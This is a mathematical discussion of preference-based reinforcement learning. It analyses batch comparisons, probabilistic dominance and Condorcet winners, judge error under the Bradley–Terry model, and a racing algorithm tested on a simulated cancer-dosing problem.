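The BSAD algorithm works backwards from the last step of the process. In each state, it compares actions in pairs, running each action $M$ times and then following the policy it has already found for the later steps. It chooses an action once the results show, with statistical confidence, that the action beats every rival more than half the time. After choosing an action for every state at one step, it moves to the preceding step.

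This can find the best action only if the best action wins its comparisons. Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that guarantees this for large enough batches. Suppose that the expected reward of any history lies between 0 and $D$, and that in every state the best action's expected reward exceeds every other action's by at least $\Delta$, given optimal play afterwards. Then the best action is the Condorcet winner in every state once $M$ is of the order of $D^2/\Delta^2$. Their proof uses

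$$M \ge \frac{8D^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

To see why, pair the runs of the best action with those of a rival. Each of the $M$ differences in reward lies between $-D$ and $D$, and their expected value is at least $\Delta$. The best action can lose only if the average of these differences falls short of its expected value by $\Delta$ or more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives

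$$P(\text{best action loses}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{M\Delta^2}{2D^2}\right).$$

With $M = 8D^2/\Delta^2$ the right-hand side is $e^{-4}$, less than 2%. For a bare majority, it only has to be below one half, which takes about $1.39\,D^2/\Delta^2$ runs. The argument applies to whole policies as well as to actions. For the safe and risky policies, $D = 10$ and $\Delta = 3$, so the lemma gives 89 runs per batch and the bare-majority bound gives 16, although two are enough. The bound is so much larger because it has to hold for every distribution of rewards in the range.

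The paper's counterexample shows that single runs may not do. In the starting state, action $a_1$ leads with probability $1/D$ to a reward of $D$ and otherwise to a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ lies between 0 and 1. Action $a_2$ always leads to a reward of 1. The expected reward of $a_1$ is

$$1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)(1 - \varepsilon),$$

which is more than 1, so $a_1$ is the better action. But it wins a single comparison only when it gets the large reward, and if $D$ is greater than 2 that happens less than half the time.

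Zhang and colleagues simulated a version of this problem with $D = 10$. BSAD settled on a worse policy with batches of two and four, but found the optimal one with large batches. It failed with the small batches because $a_1$ usually loses in them. In a batch of $M \le 10$ runs, $a_1$ wins if it gets at least one large reward, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^M$. That is 19% for batches of two and 34% for batches of four, and it first exceeds one half for batches of seven, at 52%.

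Adding runs to a batch can also lower $a_1$'s chance of winning. With $\varepsilon = 0.95$ and batches of ten, one large reward brings $a_1$'s total to 10.45 against 10, and $a_1$ wins 65% of the time. In a batch of eleven, one large reward brings the total to only 10.5 against 11, so $a_1$ needs two large rewards and its chance of winning drops to 30%. Its advantage in expected reward is only 0.045, and the lemma's guarantee applies only to batches of at least about 395,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing batches should not be much harder for people than comparing single runs, provided the batches are not unbearably large. A person can read five answers from each of two chatbots, but a batch of 395,000 is too large to read.

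Large batches also use up runs. The paper's upper bound on the number of runs is proportional to the batch size $M$ divided by the square of the probability gap, which is the best action's chance of winning minus one half. For the risky policy, this ratio is 102 with batches of two, 37 with three, 28 with five and 37 with nine. The simulation showed the same fall and rise. With a good batch size, BSAD did almost as well as Q-learning, a standard method that uses the rewards directly. It ran in 0.17 seconds, compared with 4.6 and 5.9 seconds for two methods that fit a reward model. However, the problem was tiny and the simulated judge made no mistakes.

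Larger batches help the risky policy only because the judge averages the rewards in each batch. If the judge instead paired off the runs and chose the policy that won more pairs, the safe policy would win 65% of batches of three, and its share would approach 100% as the batches grew. To average, the judge has to know that a 10 makes up for several zeros. The algorithm receives only one bit from each comparison, but that bit depends on the sizes of the rewards. A judge who can only rank outcomes, such as a doctor who can say only that survival is better than death, cannot compute an average.

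### When expected reward and majority rule agree

Symmetry is enough to reconcile the two rules. Call the total reward of a history its return, and suppose that each policy's return is symmetric about some centre, so that a result a given distance above the centre is as likely as one the same distance below. Let $X$ and $Y$ be independent returns with centres $\mu$ and $\nu$, and let $d = \mu - \nu$ be positive. Then $Z = (X - \mu) - (Y - \nu)$ is symmetric about zero, and $X - Y = Z + d$. The margin of $X$ over $Y$ is

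$$P(Z > -d) - P(Z < -d) = P(Z < d) - P(Z < -d) = P(-d \le Z < d) \ge 0.$$

The first equality holds because, by symmetry, $Z$ is as likely to lie above $-d$ as below $d$.

So the policy with the higher centre never loses, and policies with equal centres tie. A policy can beat only those with lower centres, so there are no cycles, and in any finite list the policy with the highest centre is at least a weak Condorcet winner. If the average return exists, it equals the centre, so expected reward and majority rule can differ only where majority rule gives a tie. For example, a policy that returns 11 or −9 with equal chance has an average of 1, but it only ties with a policy that always returns 0. When returns are normally distributed, policies with different averages never tie, so the two rankings are identical.

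Both returns must be symmetric. The safe policy's return is symmetric because it never varies, but the risky policy's return is not. Its average over a large batch of independent runs is close to symmetric, because that average approaches a normal distribution as the batch grows.

Stochastic dominance also guarantees that a policy beats another more often than it loses to it in independent runs, provided that there are finitely many grades of result and the two distributions differ. Let $A(u)$ and $B(u)$ be the results at percentile $u$ of the two policies' distributions. If A dominates B, then $A(u)$ is at least as good as $B(u)$ at every percentile. If we draw two percentiles $u$ and $v$ independently, $B(u)$ and $B(v)$ are equally likely to beat each other. Replacing $B(u)$ with $A(u)$ makes no comparison worse, so A is at least as likely to win as to lose. Because the distributions differ,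 $A(u)$ is strictly better than $B(u)$ over some range of percentiles. For $u$ in that range, $B(v)$ sometimes has the same grade as $B(u)$, since there are finitely many grades, and the replacement turns that tie into a win. A's margin over B is therefore positive.

So if stochastic dominance ranks every pair of policies, probabilistic dominance ranks them in the same order, and the top policy is a Condorcet winner. Expected reward also gives the same order, provided that better histories get higher scores. Even without a complete order, a policy is a Condorcet winner if it stochastically dominates each of the others. For example, one delivery route can dominate another when it is five minutes shorter and the delays on both have the same distribution. Stochastic dominance does not rank the safe and risky policies.

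Symmetry and dominance are separate conditions. Two normal return distributions with different spreads are both symmetric, but neither dominates the other. Skewed distributions can still be fully ordered by dominance.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Real judges err, and under the Bradley–Terry model they err more often when two histories are close. If the histories have returns $x$ and $y$, the judge prefers the first with probability

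$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - y)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply the judge tells them apart. With $\beta = 0.5$ the judge picks the better of two histories one point apart 62% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$, 88% of the time. Comparisons between fixed histories still can't form a cycle.

For policies we average over both runs as well as over the judge's errors. The chance of preferring $x$ minus the chance of preferring $y$ is

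$$2P - 1 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\beta(x-y)}{2}\right),$$

which is another choice of $\varphi$. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. When $\beta$ is small, the margin is therefore nearly proportional to the difference in average return. When $\beta$ is large, it is nearly the margin under a flawless judge. A single number takes us from expected reward to probabilistic dominance.

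The risky policy's margin over the safe one is now

$$0.4\tanh(4.5\beta) - 0.6\tanh(0.5\beta).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ this is 0.391 − 0.147 = 0.244, so the risky policy wins. With $\beta = 2$ it is 0.400 − 0.457 = −0.057, so the safe policy wins. The winner changes at $\beta \approx 1.61$. The worse judge, with $\beta = 0.5$, sides with the policy that has the better average because it almost never overlooks a lead of 9 but often overlooks a lead of 1, which discounts the safe policy's many small wins.

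The dice show that the same number can decide whether there is a winner at all. Write $t_d = \tanh(\beta d/2)$ for the margin that a lead of $d$ points produces. Of the 36 equally likely results for A against B, A leads by one point in 25, trails by two in 10 and trails by five in 1. Each of the other two pairs has a one-point lead in half of all results, a two-point deficit in five twelfths and a four-point lead in one twelfth. Hence

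$$m(A,B) = \frac{25t_1 - 10t_2 - t_5}{36}, \qquad m(B,C) = m(C,A) = \frac{6t_1 - 5t_2 + t_4}{12}.$$

| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.2449 | 0.7616 |
| $t_2$ | 0.4621 | 0.9640 |
| $t_4$ | 0.7616 | 0.9993 |
| $t_5$ | 0.8483 | 0.9999 |
| $m(A,B)$ | (6.123 − 4.621 − 0.848)/36 = 0.018 | (19.040 − 9.640 − 1.000)/36 = 0.233 |
| $m(B,C)$ and $m(C,A)$ | (1.470 − 2.311 + 0.762)/12 = −0.007 | (4.570 − 4.820 + 0.999)/12 = 0.062 |

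With $\beta = 0.5$, A beats B 50.9% of the time and C 50.3% of the time, so A is the strict Condorcet winner. With $\beta = 2$, A beats B 61.7% of the time, B beats C 53.1% of the time and C beats A 53.1% of the time, which is the original cycle with smaller margins. A beats B at every positive $\beta$. The other two results both reverse at a $\beta$ of about 1.14, where the judge picks an option that scores one point higher 76% of the time.

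A's win at $\beta = 0.5$ would be hard to detect. It would take about 90,000 comparisons to separate A's margin over C from zero by two standard errors. The value of $\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every face by four has the same effect as raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2.

### Should the size of a win count?

The usual reason to ignore how much better one outcome is than another is that nobody has measured the difference, so the designer would have to invent the numbers. In a car race that Gilbert and colleagues describe, the policy that maximises expected reward depends heavily on the penalty the designer picks for leaving the track.

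A judge's mistakes can supply some of the missing information about the size of gaps in value, which error-free judgements do not reveal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of preferring one history to another equals $\beta(x - y)$, so enough repeated judgements reveal the relative sizes of the gaps. Reward models rely on this, but it works only if errors become rarer because the gap in value is larger, and not, say, because the difference is easier to see.

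Size may also matter less to someone who faces a decision only once, a case that Weng mentions. In the batch table, the safe policy succeeds 60% of the time for a single choice, while the risky policy succeeds 99% of the time when the results of nine choices are added up. Someone who wants to end up ahead should therefore choose the safe policy for a single choice and the risky one for nine. But a person making a single choice may also care about how much they get. If 10 is worth ten times as much to them as 1, a 40% chance of 10 is worth more than a certain 1, even if they choose only once.

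The margin of victory doesn't matter in a contest, because a win by a second counts as much as a win by a minute. But the argument for choosing the policy that wins more often strictly applies only to contests between two players. Suppose eleven players compete and ten of them play safe. If the eleventh also plays safe, all eleven tie, and a random draw gives each a 9% chance of the prize. If the eleventh takes the risk instead, that player wins outright 40% of the time. In a large field the aim is to beat everyone at once, which is a different criterion from beating each rival more often than not.

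#### The axioms behind the rule

A more general defence starts from principles that a person's preferences might satisfy. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, derives probabilistic dominance from four axioms on preferences between lotteries. The axioms can be applied to policies because a policy, seen from the start of a run, is a lottery over histories. Three of them are standard. Solvability requires that if you prefer $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Convexity requires that if two lotteries are both better than $q$, any mixture of them is too. Symmetry requires that the degree to which $p$ beats $q$ is the negative of the degree to which $q$ beats $p$. Together these three lead to the general formula with $\varphi$, which still allows the size of a win to matter.

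The fourth axiom, called fanning-in, removes the sizes. It concerns lotteries that almost always give the best outcome, or almost always the worst. Suppose one lottery gives the best outcome except for a small chance $p$ of a bad one, and another gives the best outcome except for a chance $q$ of a middling one. Under probabilistic dominance the two are equally good when

$$q = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 1% chance of the bad outcome is therefore as acceptable as a 1.01% chance of the middling one. As $p$ shrinks, the two chances become equal, and only the chance of missing the best outcome matters. Under expected utility, the ratio of $q$ to $p$ would stay fixed at a level set by how much worse the bad outcome is. Blavatskyy's working paper of the same title uses a slightly different list of five axioms, and in it he concedes that fanning-in is arguably the least intuitive of them.

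#### Rare disasters

It is also the axiom most open to a serious objection. Suppose a policy earns 2 in 99% of runs and loses 10,000 in the rest, while the safe policy still earns 1. The dangerous policy beats the safe one by a margin of 0.98, although it earns about −98 on average. Replacing the loss of 10,000 with a return of 0 would leave the margin unchanged.

Comparing batches of runs helps only if the batches are large enough that the dangerous policy's batch is likely to contain a disaster. That policy's batch has the higher average whenever it contains no disaster, and the chance of that stays above one half for batches of up to 68 runs. In general, a batch needs about $0.69/p$ runs before it is more likely than not to contain a disaster of probability $p$. For a disaster with one chance in a million, that is nearly 700,000 runs.

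Blavatskyy's answer is that the rule is only a rule of thumb for lotteries with equal or similar expected values, and the expected values of these two policies are far apart. But checking that condition requires numerical rewards, which a designer with purely ordinal data doesn't have.

Another answer uses only the order. One criterion that Gilbert and colleagues list ranks policies by their chance of reaching a given threshold. A designer could set the threshold just above disaster, discard every policy whose chance of falling below it is too high, and apply majority rule to the rest. Someone must still say which histories are disasters and how much risk is acceptable, but not how bad a disaster is. Estimating a very small chance of disaster still takes a great many runs.

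#### The conflict with expected utility

Expected utility theory rests on an independence axiom. If you prefer $q$ to $p$, you should still prefer $q$ after a coin toss replaces each of them, half the time, with the same third lottery. Probabilistic dominance violates this axiom even with only three grades of outcome. Let $p$ be a certain middling history, and let $q$ be good with probability 0.55 and bad with probability 0.45, so that $q$ wins by 0.10. If a bad history replaces each of them half the time, the new $q$ is good, and therefore wins, with probability 0.275. The new $p$ wins when it is middling and the new $q$ is bad, which has probability 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.3625. The preference therefore reverses, and $p$ wins by 0.0875.

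The reversal depends on each policy having its own coin. With a shared coin, both policies would be bad at the same time, and $q$ would keep half its lead. Anyone who imagines a single toss affecting both policies alike will find the reversal unreasonable.

Defenders reply that people often break the independence axiom, and Brandl and Brandt cite the Allais paradox as an example. People first choose between a certain million and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the certain million and then the chance of five million, a combination that expected utility rules out. Probabilistic dominance doesn't predict this combination either, because it chooses the gamble in the first problem, by a margin of 0.09, and the chance of five million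 in the second, by 0.001. The paradox is therefore evidence that independence doesn't describe how people choose, but it doesn't support majority rule.

Other experiments are more favorable to it. Fanning-in implies that people take more risks when the best outcome is likely. Blavatskyy reports that in a 1989 study by Conlisk, 80% of subjects chose the riskier gamble when the best outcome was likely, against 53% when the middling outcome was likely. He also acknowledges considerable evidence for the opposite pattern, especially when most of the probability lies on intermediate outcomes. In any case, how people choose is at most indirect evidence about how a policy should be chosen.

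Majority rule is also an unusual form of regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982. Regret theory compares what a person got with what the other option would have given, and normally assumes that one large regret weighs more than the small regrets that add up to it. Majority rule gives every loss the same weight, so two small losses weigh twice as much as a single loss equal to their sum. Blavatskyy therefore calls this version regret-seeking.

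#### Cycles and the choice of a best option

Transitivity is not among these axioms, and with four or more grades it fails. Many people consider that reason enough to reject the rule. Brandl and Brandt argue that we want transitivity only because it guarantees a best option and consistent choices, and that both are available without it when lotteries are allowed. For the best option, they cite a 1971 theorem by Sonnenschein. If preferences are convex, and small changes to the lotteries never overturn a strict preference, then every closed and convex set of lotteries contains one that no other lottery in the set beats.

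Brandl and Brandt use two tests of consistency. A lottery chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it, and a lottery chosen from each of two sets should also be chosen from the set containing both and all mixtures of their members. They prove that choices pass both tests exactly when they maximise a continuous and convex preference, whether or not it is transitive. This answers the charge that intransitive preferences are irrational, but only for someone who can choose a lottery.

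#### Why voters' intensities drop out

Another reason to ignore size when there are many judges is that their scores may have no common unit. Brandl and Brandt give an example with two people, each scoring three options from 0 to 1. The first gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. Adding the scores puts the first option ahead of the second, by 4/3 to 1. If the first person's score for the second option rises from 0 to 1/2, the second option moves ahead, by 3/2 to 4/3, although both people still rank these two options as before. The only change in the rankings is that the first person now prefers the second option to the third, which should not affect a choice between the first two.

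This problem is general, which is why their version of Arrow's theorem requires each voter to compare lotteries by probabilistic dominance. With four or more options and a sufficiently rich range of possible preferences, the theorem's conditions allow $\varphi$ to take only the values 1, 0 and −1.

The theorem gives a single judge no reason to ignore the size of differences, since one person's scores don't have to share a unit with anyone else's. It is also a much weaker argument when outcomes are measured in units that everyone shares, such as years of life, because the scores then don't need to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That rescaling let the third option affect the other two.

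## Choosing a cancer drug dose from sampled histories

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) developed a method that learns only from a judge's preferences between histories, without rewards. Their paper, *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm*, is an early full treatment of the rule. It covers how to estimate win probabilities from samples, how to rank policies when there are cycles, and when a winner exists. They tested the method on the simulated cancer treatment that deducts 60 points for a death. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) had introduced that simulation in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, and Fürnkranz and colleagues had already replaced its rewards with comparisons between histories.

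### Six months of treatment

Two numbers describe a patient, the tumour size $S$ and the toxicity $X$, which is higher the worse the patient feels. Each month the policy chooses a dose $D$ between 0 and 1, and the numbers change to

$$S' = S + 0.1\max(X, X_0) - 1.2(D - 0.5),$$
$$X' = X + 0.15\max(S, S_0) + 1.2(D - 0.5),$$

where $S_0$ and $X_0$ are the starting values. (Fürnkranz and colleagues have the 0.1 and the 0.15 the other way round.) Once the tumour has gone it doesn't return. The patient's chance of dying in the month is

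$$1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{\,S' + X' - 4}\right).$$

The risk of death depends only on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. A higher dose shrinks the tumour and raises the toxicity by the same amount, so it does not immediately change the risk. For a patient who starts with $S = X = 1$, a full dose gives a tumour size of 0.5 and a toxicity of 1.75, while a dose of 0.1 gives 1.58 and 0.67. The sum is 2.25 in both cases, and the chance of dying that month is 16%.

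The dose affects later survival, mainly because a low dose lets toxicity fall once the tumour has gone. If this patient gets a dose of 0.5 every month, the chance of surviving all six months is about 6%. With three months at full dose and then three months without the drug, it is about 22%.

### Comparing two treated patients

A history in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and two histories that both end in death are incomparable. If both patients survive, the better history is the one that Pareto-dominates the other on highest toxicity and final tumour size. The histories are incomparable if one patient had the lower toxicity and the other ended with the smaller tumour. An incomparable pair counts as half a win for each policy, so a policy's share of wins is $(1+m)/2$, as with ties.

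Suppose that patients survive with probability $a$ under policy A and $b$ under policy B, and let $q$ be A's margin among pairs in which both survive. Then

$$m(A,B) = a(1-b) - b(1-a) + ab\,q = a - b + ab\,q.$$

Tumour size and toxicity affect only the last term. If A saves 15% of patients and B saves 10%, the margin is $0.05 + 0.015q$, which is positive even if every survivor under B is better off than every survivor under A. When few patients survive, the rule therefore ranks policies by survival rate, and tumour size and toxicity can change the ranking only when survival rates are nearly equal.

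### Estimating a win share

To estimate A's win share, run each policy $n$ times and compare every history from A with every history from B. The estimate $\hat s$ is A's average score over these $n^2$ comparisons. In the following example with three patients each, the survivors' highest toxicity and final tumour size are in brackets:

| | B1 survives (2.5, 1.5) | B2 dies | B3 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
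| A1 survives (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 survives (3, 0.5) | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| A3 dies | 0 | ½ | ½ |

A scores 6.5 out of 9, a win share of 0.72. The margin formula gives the same share. With $a = 2/3$, $b = 1/3$ and $q = 1/2$, the margin is $m = 4/9$, and $(1 + 4/9)/2 = 0.72$.

Statisticians call this average the Mann–Whitney statistic. Its $n^2$ comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same $2n$ histories, but they still give a more precise estimate than matching each history with a single opponent. If the two policies have the same continuous distribution of fully ranked results, the variance of the estimate is about $1/(6n)$, compared with $1/(4n)$ for single opponents.

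Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the bound for batches of runs, covers this statistic too. The true win share lies in the interval

$$\hat s \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the half-width, which is the distance from the estimate to either end, is 0.78 with three histories per policy, so the table above tells us nothing reliable. With 100 histories it is 0.14.

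Those 100 histories per policy require 10,000 comparisons. This takes little computation when the comparisons use a formula, as they do here, but a human judge could not make so many. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model to make some of the comparisons in the judge's place.

### The race

In the experiment a policy is itself a formula,

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 S + \theta_2 X)}},$$

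so the two weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine it completely. A standard search program called CMA-ES proposes seven pairs of weights, keeps the best three, and uses them to decide where to look for the next seven. It needs only the order of the candidates, not their scores, so a ranking based on comparisons can replace one based on average reward.

The method ranks the candidates with a racing algorithm, which keeps sampling only where the outcome is still in doubt. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013) had already studied races between options known only through pairwise preferences, in *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*. Suppose that there are $K$ candidates and the search wants the best $\kappa$. At the start every pair of candidates is open. Each round then goes as follows:

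1. Run every policy that belongs to an open pair once more.
2. Update the estimated win share and its interval for every open pair.
3. Record a win for a policy if the whole interval lies above one half, and a loss if it all lies below.
4. Discard a policy if at least $\kappa$ rivals already have more wins than it can still reach. A policy with $o$ losses can reach at most $K - 1 - o$ wins. Select a policy if it already has more wins than at least $K - \kappa$ rivals can still reach.
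5. Close every pair that has a recorded result, and every pair in which both policies have been selected or discarded.

The race ends when no pair is open or when the number of rounds reaches a cap, $n_{\max}$. The algorithm then ranks the policies by their recorded wins. (The paper's pseudocode interchanges the tests for selecting and discarding, which does no harm with the numbers of candidates in its experiments.)

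The race looks at up to $K^2$ intervals in each of up to $n_{\max}$ rounds, and any of them could be wrong. To keep the total chance of an error below $\delta$, the algorithm allows each interval an error of only $\delta/(K^2 n_{\max})$. The half-width becomes

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}.$$

### How many histories a race needs

In one set of tests, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used $K = 10$, $n_{\max} = 300$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes the logarithm 14.0. A half-width of 0.1 then requires $14.0/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 700$ histories per policy, but the cap is 300, which gives a half-width of 0.15.

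Their theorem on the cost of a race gives a smaller number. If $\Delta$ is the distance between one half and a policy's closest win share against any rival, the theorem limits the number of histories from that policy to

$$\frac{1}{4\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta},$$

which is 350 when $\Delta = 0.1$. This constant is too small. After 350 histories the half-width is 0.14, so the algorithm would record a win for a policy with a true share of 0.60 only if the estimate happened to exceed 0.64.

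For a guarantee, the half-width must be below $\Delta/2$. An estimate can be a full half-width too low while its interval still contains the true share, and the lower end of the interval is then two half-widths below the truth. The condition gives $2\ln(2K^2 n_{\max}/\delta)/\Delta^2$, eight times the number in the theorem. The following table keeps the settings above, including the 300 inside the logarithm:

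| True win share | Theorem as stated | Half-width equals $\Delta$ | Win guaranteed if the intervals hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88 | 175 | 700 |
| 60% | 350 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 55% | 1,400 | 2,800 | 11,200 |

In the middle column, the algorithm records the win about half the time. With the larger constant, and a cap high enough to allow it, the theorem's main conclusion holds, and the race finds the right $\kappa$ policies with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that no two policies are exactly tied. Near ties require many histories, since halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number needed. *PAC Rank Elicitation through Adaptive Sampling of Stochastic Pairwise Preferences*, by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Hüllermeier, has the easier goal of finding a ranking that is probably close to the right one.

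### Why rank by the number of rivals beaten?

When three policies form a cycle, it is not obvious which two are best. Ranking policies by their Copeland score, the number of rivals each one beats, always gives an order, though it may contain ties.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues justify this choice with the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of policies that each beat every policy outside it. A strict Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only policy in the group. If three policies form a cycle and each beats every policy outside the cycle, the group consists of those three.

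Every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than every policy outside it. Suppose the set contains $M$ of the $K$ policies. Each member beats all $K - M$ outsiders, so its score is at least $K - M$. An outsider loses to all $M$ members, so it can beat at most the other $K - M - 1$ outsiders. A race that correctly returns the $\kappa$ policies with the highest Copeland scores therefore returns the whole Smith set if $\kappa \ge M$, and only members of the set otherwise.

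With exact ties, a weak Condorcet winner may not have the highest Copeland score. The paper defines a Condorcet winner in this weak sense, as an option that loses to none, and states that such a winner always has the highest score. The three dice give a counterexample. The 26-sided die with the same distribution as their winning lottery ties with all three, so it is the only weak Condorcet winner among the four. But it beats none of them, so it ranks last with a Copeland score of 0, while the other dice each score 1.

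The Copeland score also depends on which policies are being compared. Dice A, B and C have one win each. Adding a copy of B gives A two wins and puts it first, although A itself has not changed. An evolutionary search often produces nearly identical candidates, so such duplicates could affect which ones it keeps. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that the Copeland ranking is not necessarily the best choice and that voting theory offers many others.

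Cycles can hardly matter in the cancer problem when few patients survive. Suppose policies A, B and C form a cycle. When we add up the three margins, the differences in survival cancel, and only the terms for pairs of survivors remain. If no policy saves more than 20% of patients, each term is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the smallest margin in the cycle is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a win share of 52%.

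### Winners among infinitely many policies

The weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can take any values, so the minimax theorem for finite lists of options doesn't directly apply. With infinitely many options, there may be no unbeaten lottery. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, any lottery over numbers loses to a large enough number.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. Write $\theta$ for a policy's list of weights. The conditions are that:

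- the states can be listed one by one;
- the probability of each next state varies continuously with the action, and the action varies continuously with $\theta$;
- the allowed values of $\theta$ form a compact set, which means that they are bounded and include their limits;
- the judge's preferences depend only on the states visited, not on the actions.

Some mixed policy then loses to no other policy, mixed or not. The paper calls it a randomised policy that is a Condorcet winner, and it is a von Neumann winner over a continuous range of policies. In the proof, the probability of a given sequence of states is a product of transition probabilities, so it varies continuously with $\theta$. The margin between two policies is therefore also continuous. A theorem by Glicksberg guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies for any game with continuous payoffs and compact sets of choices.

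The cancer experiment doesn't meet these conditions. Tumour size and toxicity are real numbers, which can't be listed one by one. They also change deterministically, so the probability of reaching a particular value jumps from 0 to 1 at the exact dose that produces it. And the paper sets no limits on the weights. But a computer stores each weight as one of finitely many numbers, so the finite minimax theorem still guarantees a winning lottery.

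#### The condition for a single winning policy

A second result guarantees a single policy that loses to no other if two further conditions hold. The set of allowed $\theta$ must be convex, and the transition probabilities must be uniformly quasiconcave in $\theta$. A function is quasiconcave if its value anywhere on the line between two points is at least the smaller of its values at those points. The uniformity requirement is the problem, because for any two values of $\theta$, the same one must give the smaller or equal probability for every transition from every state to every next state.

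Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this condition quite strong. In fact, only policies that all behave alike can satisfy it. Suppose that $\theta$ gives the smaller or equal probability for every transition:

$$P(s' \mid s, \pi_\theta(s)) \le P(s' \mid s, \pi_{\theta'}(s)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } s',$$

where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the action that the policy with weights $\theta$ takes in state $s$. For a fixed $s$, the probabilities on each side add up to 1 over all next states $s'$. If any one inequality were strict, the left-hand total would be smaller than the right-hand one, so all of them must be equalities. For instance, if one policy raises a patient's chance of recovery from 60% to 70%, it lowers the chance of not recovering from 40% to 30%, and the condition fails.

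The second result is therefore true but trivial, because it applies only when every policy gives the same probability to every sequence of states, in which case all the policies tie.

The earlier result for three grades of history gives a more useful condition. It ranks policies by a score that depends only on the probabilities of a good, a middling and a bad history. When these probabilities vary continuously with $\theta$ and the allowed values of $\theta$ form a compact set, some policy attains the highest score and is a weak Condorcet winner. The policies can differ from one another. The result applies to a judge who looks only at survival, but not to one who also compares tumour size and toxicity.

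### Races between known distributions

Busa-Fekete and colleagues first tested the race on picking the best five of ten random quantities. They compared it with the Hoeffding race, an older algorithm that ranks quantities by their average value. In one test, the quantities had normal distributions. In the other, each quantity was 0 or 1 with equal chance, plus its own fixed amount. All these distributions are symmetric, so the correct five were the same for both algorithms.

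In 1,000 repetitions at each of ten difficulty levels, the comparison-based race needed significantly fewer samples and in most cases was at least as accurate. In the coin-toss test, the number of samples hardly changed with the size of the bonuses, because as long as the bonuses are below 1, the option with the larger bonus wins 75% of comparisons whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.5.

The paper attributes the saving to the statistical efficiency of the Mann–Whitney statistic. For the normal distributions, the choice of bound probably mattered too, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a range for the values. A win share always lies between 0 and 1, but the researchers had to assume a range for the normal quantities. They chose 8, which makes the interval for an average eight times as wide as the interval for a win share. Two averages would then need to be far apart before the older algorithm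 could separate them, even though the variances were at most 1. The tests show that comparisons can work well, but they don't show that comparisons contain more information than the numbers behind them.

### The treatment experiment

The researchers compared their method with an otherwise similar search that used average reward, with SARSA (a standard method that learns from rewards), and with the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, which learns to rank actions. They included constant doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and a policy that picked one of these at random each month. Each learning method had 10,000 simulated treatments to learn from. The researchers then tested the resulting policy on 300 virtual patients and repeated the whole process 100 times.

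The new method was on the Pareto front for average tumour size and average highest toxicity, which means that no other method did better on one without doing worse on the other. This is easy to achieve, because almost any change in dose improves one measure and worsens the other. In the earlier experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, all four constant doses and the random policy were also on the front. Their learned policy met a stricter standard, because no lottery over the constant doses could match it on both measures.

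Busa-Fekete and colleagues add that their method stays on the Pareto front when the death rate becomes a third criterion. This is guaranteed unless a rival ties with their method on both of the first two criteria, because a rival must now do at least as well on all three to dominate it.

They take the death rate from a plot whose vertical axis is labelled "Survival rate" and runs from 0 to 0.2. Almost certainly, the label is right and the word "death" in the text is a mistake. A death rate below 20% would be implausible in a model where a patient who starts with $S = X = 1$ has a 6% chance of surviving on a constant dose of 0.5. The average total reward in the experiment is also between −70 and −40, which fits a group in which most patients die, since each death subtracts 60 points. The researchers also later change the model to raise the survival rate.

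SARSA learned fastest, and its final reward was similar to the other methods'. Up to about 4,000 training treatments, the two preference-based methods had better survival rates than the two reward-based ones. However, most pairs of histories contained little information. For example, if 85% of patients die under each policy, 72% of pairs consist of two deaths.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a less deadly model, in which survival rates reached about 45%. The two preference-based methods now had the best survival rates, but their rewards were no better than those of the constant and random doses. Busa-Fekete and colleagues conclude that the reward function does not express the real aim of the treatment. That follows if the aim is to put survival first, as their comparisons do. Each group of methods did well on the measure it was trained for, so the experiment shows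 that the two measures rank the methods differently, and a doctor still has to choose between them.

The race's guarantee had little to do with these results. The researchers let the cap on histories per policy rise from 3 to at most 100. With seven candidates and their chosen error level, $\delta = 0.2$, the half-width at 100 histories is 0.23. They used a less cautious correction, but even with no correction the half-width would be 0.11. In the first model, no method saved more than about 20% of patients. A policy with that survival rate can't have a true win share above 60%, because its margin can't exceed its survival rate. The algorithm could therefore seldom have recorded a win. Candidates with no recorded wins all rank equal, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

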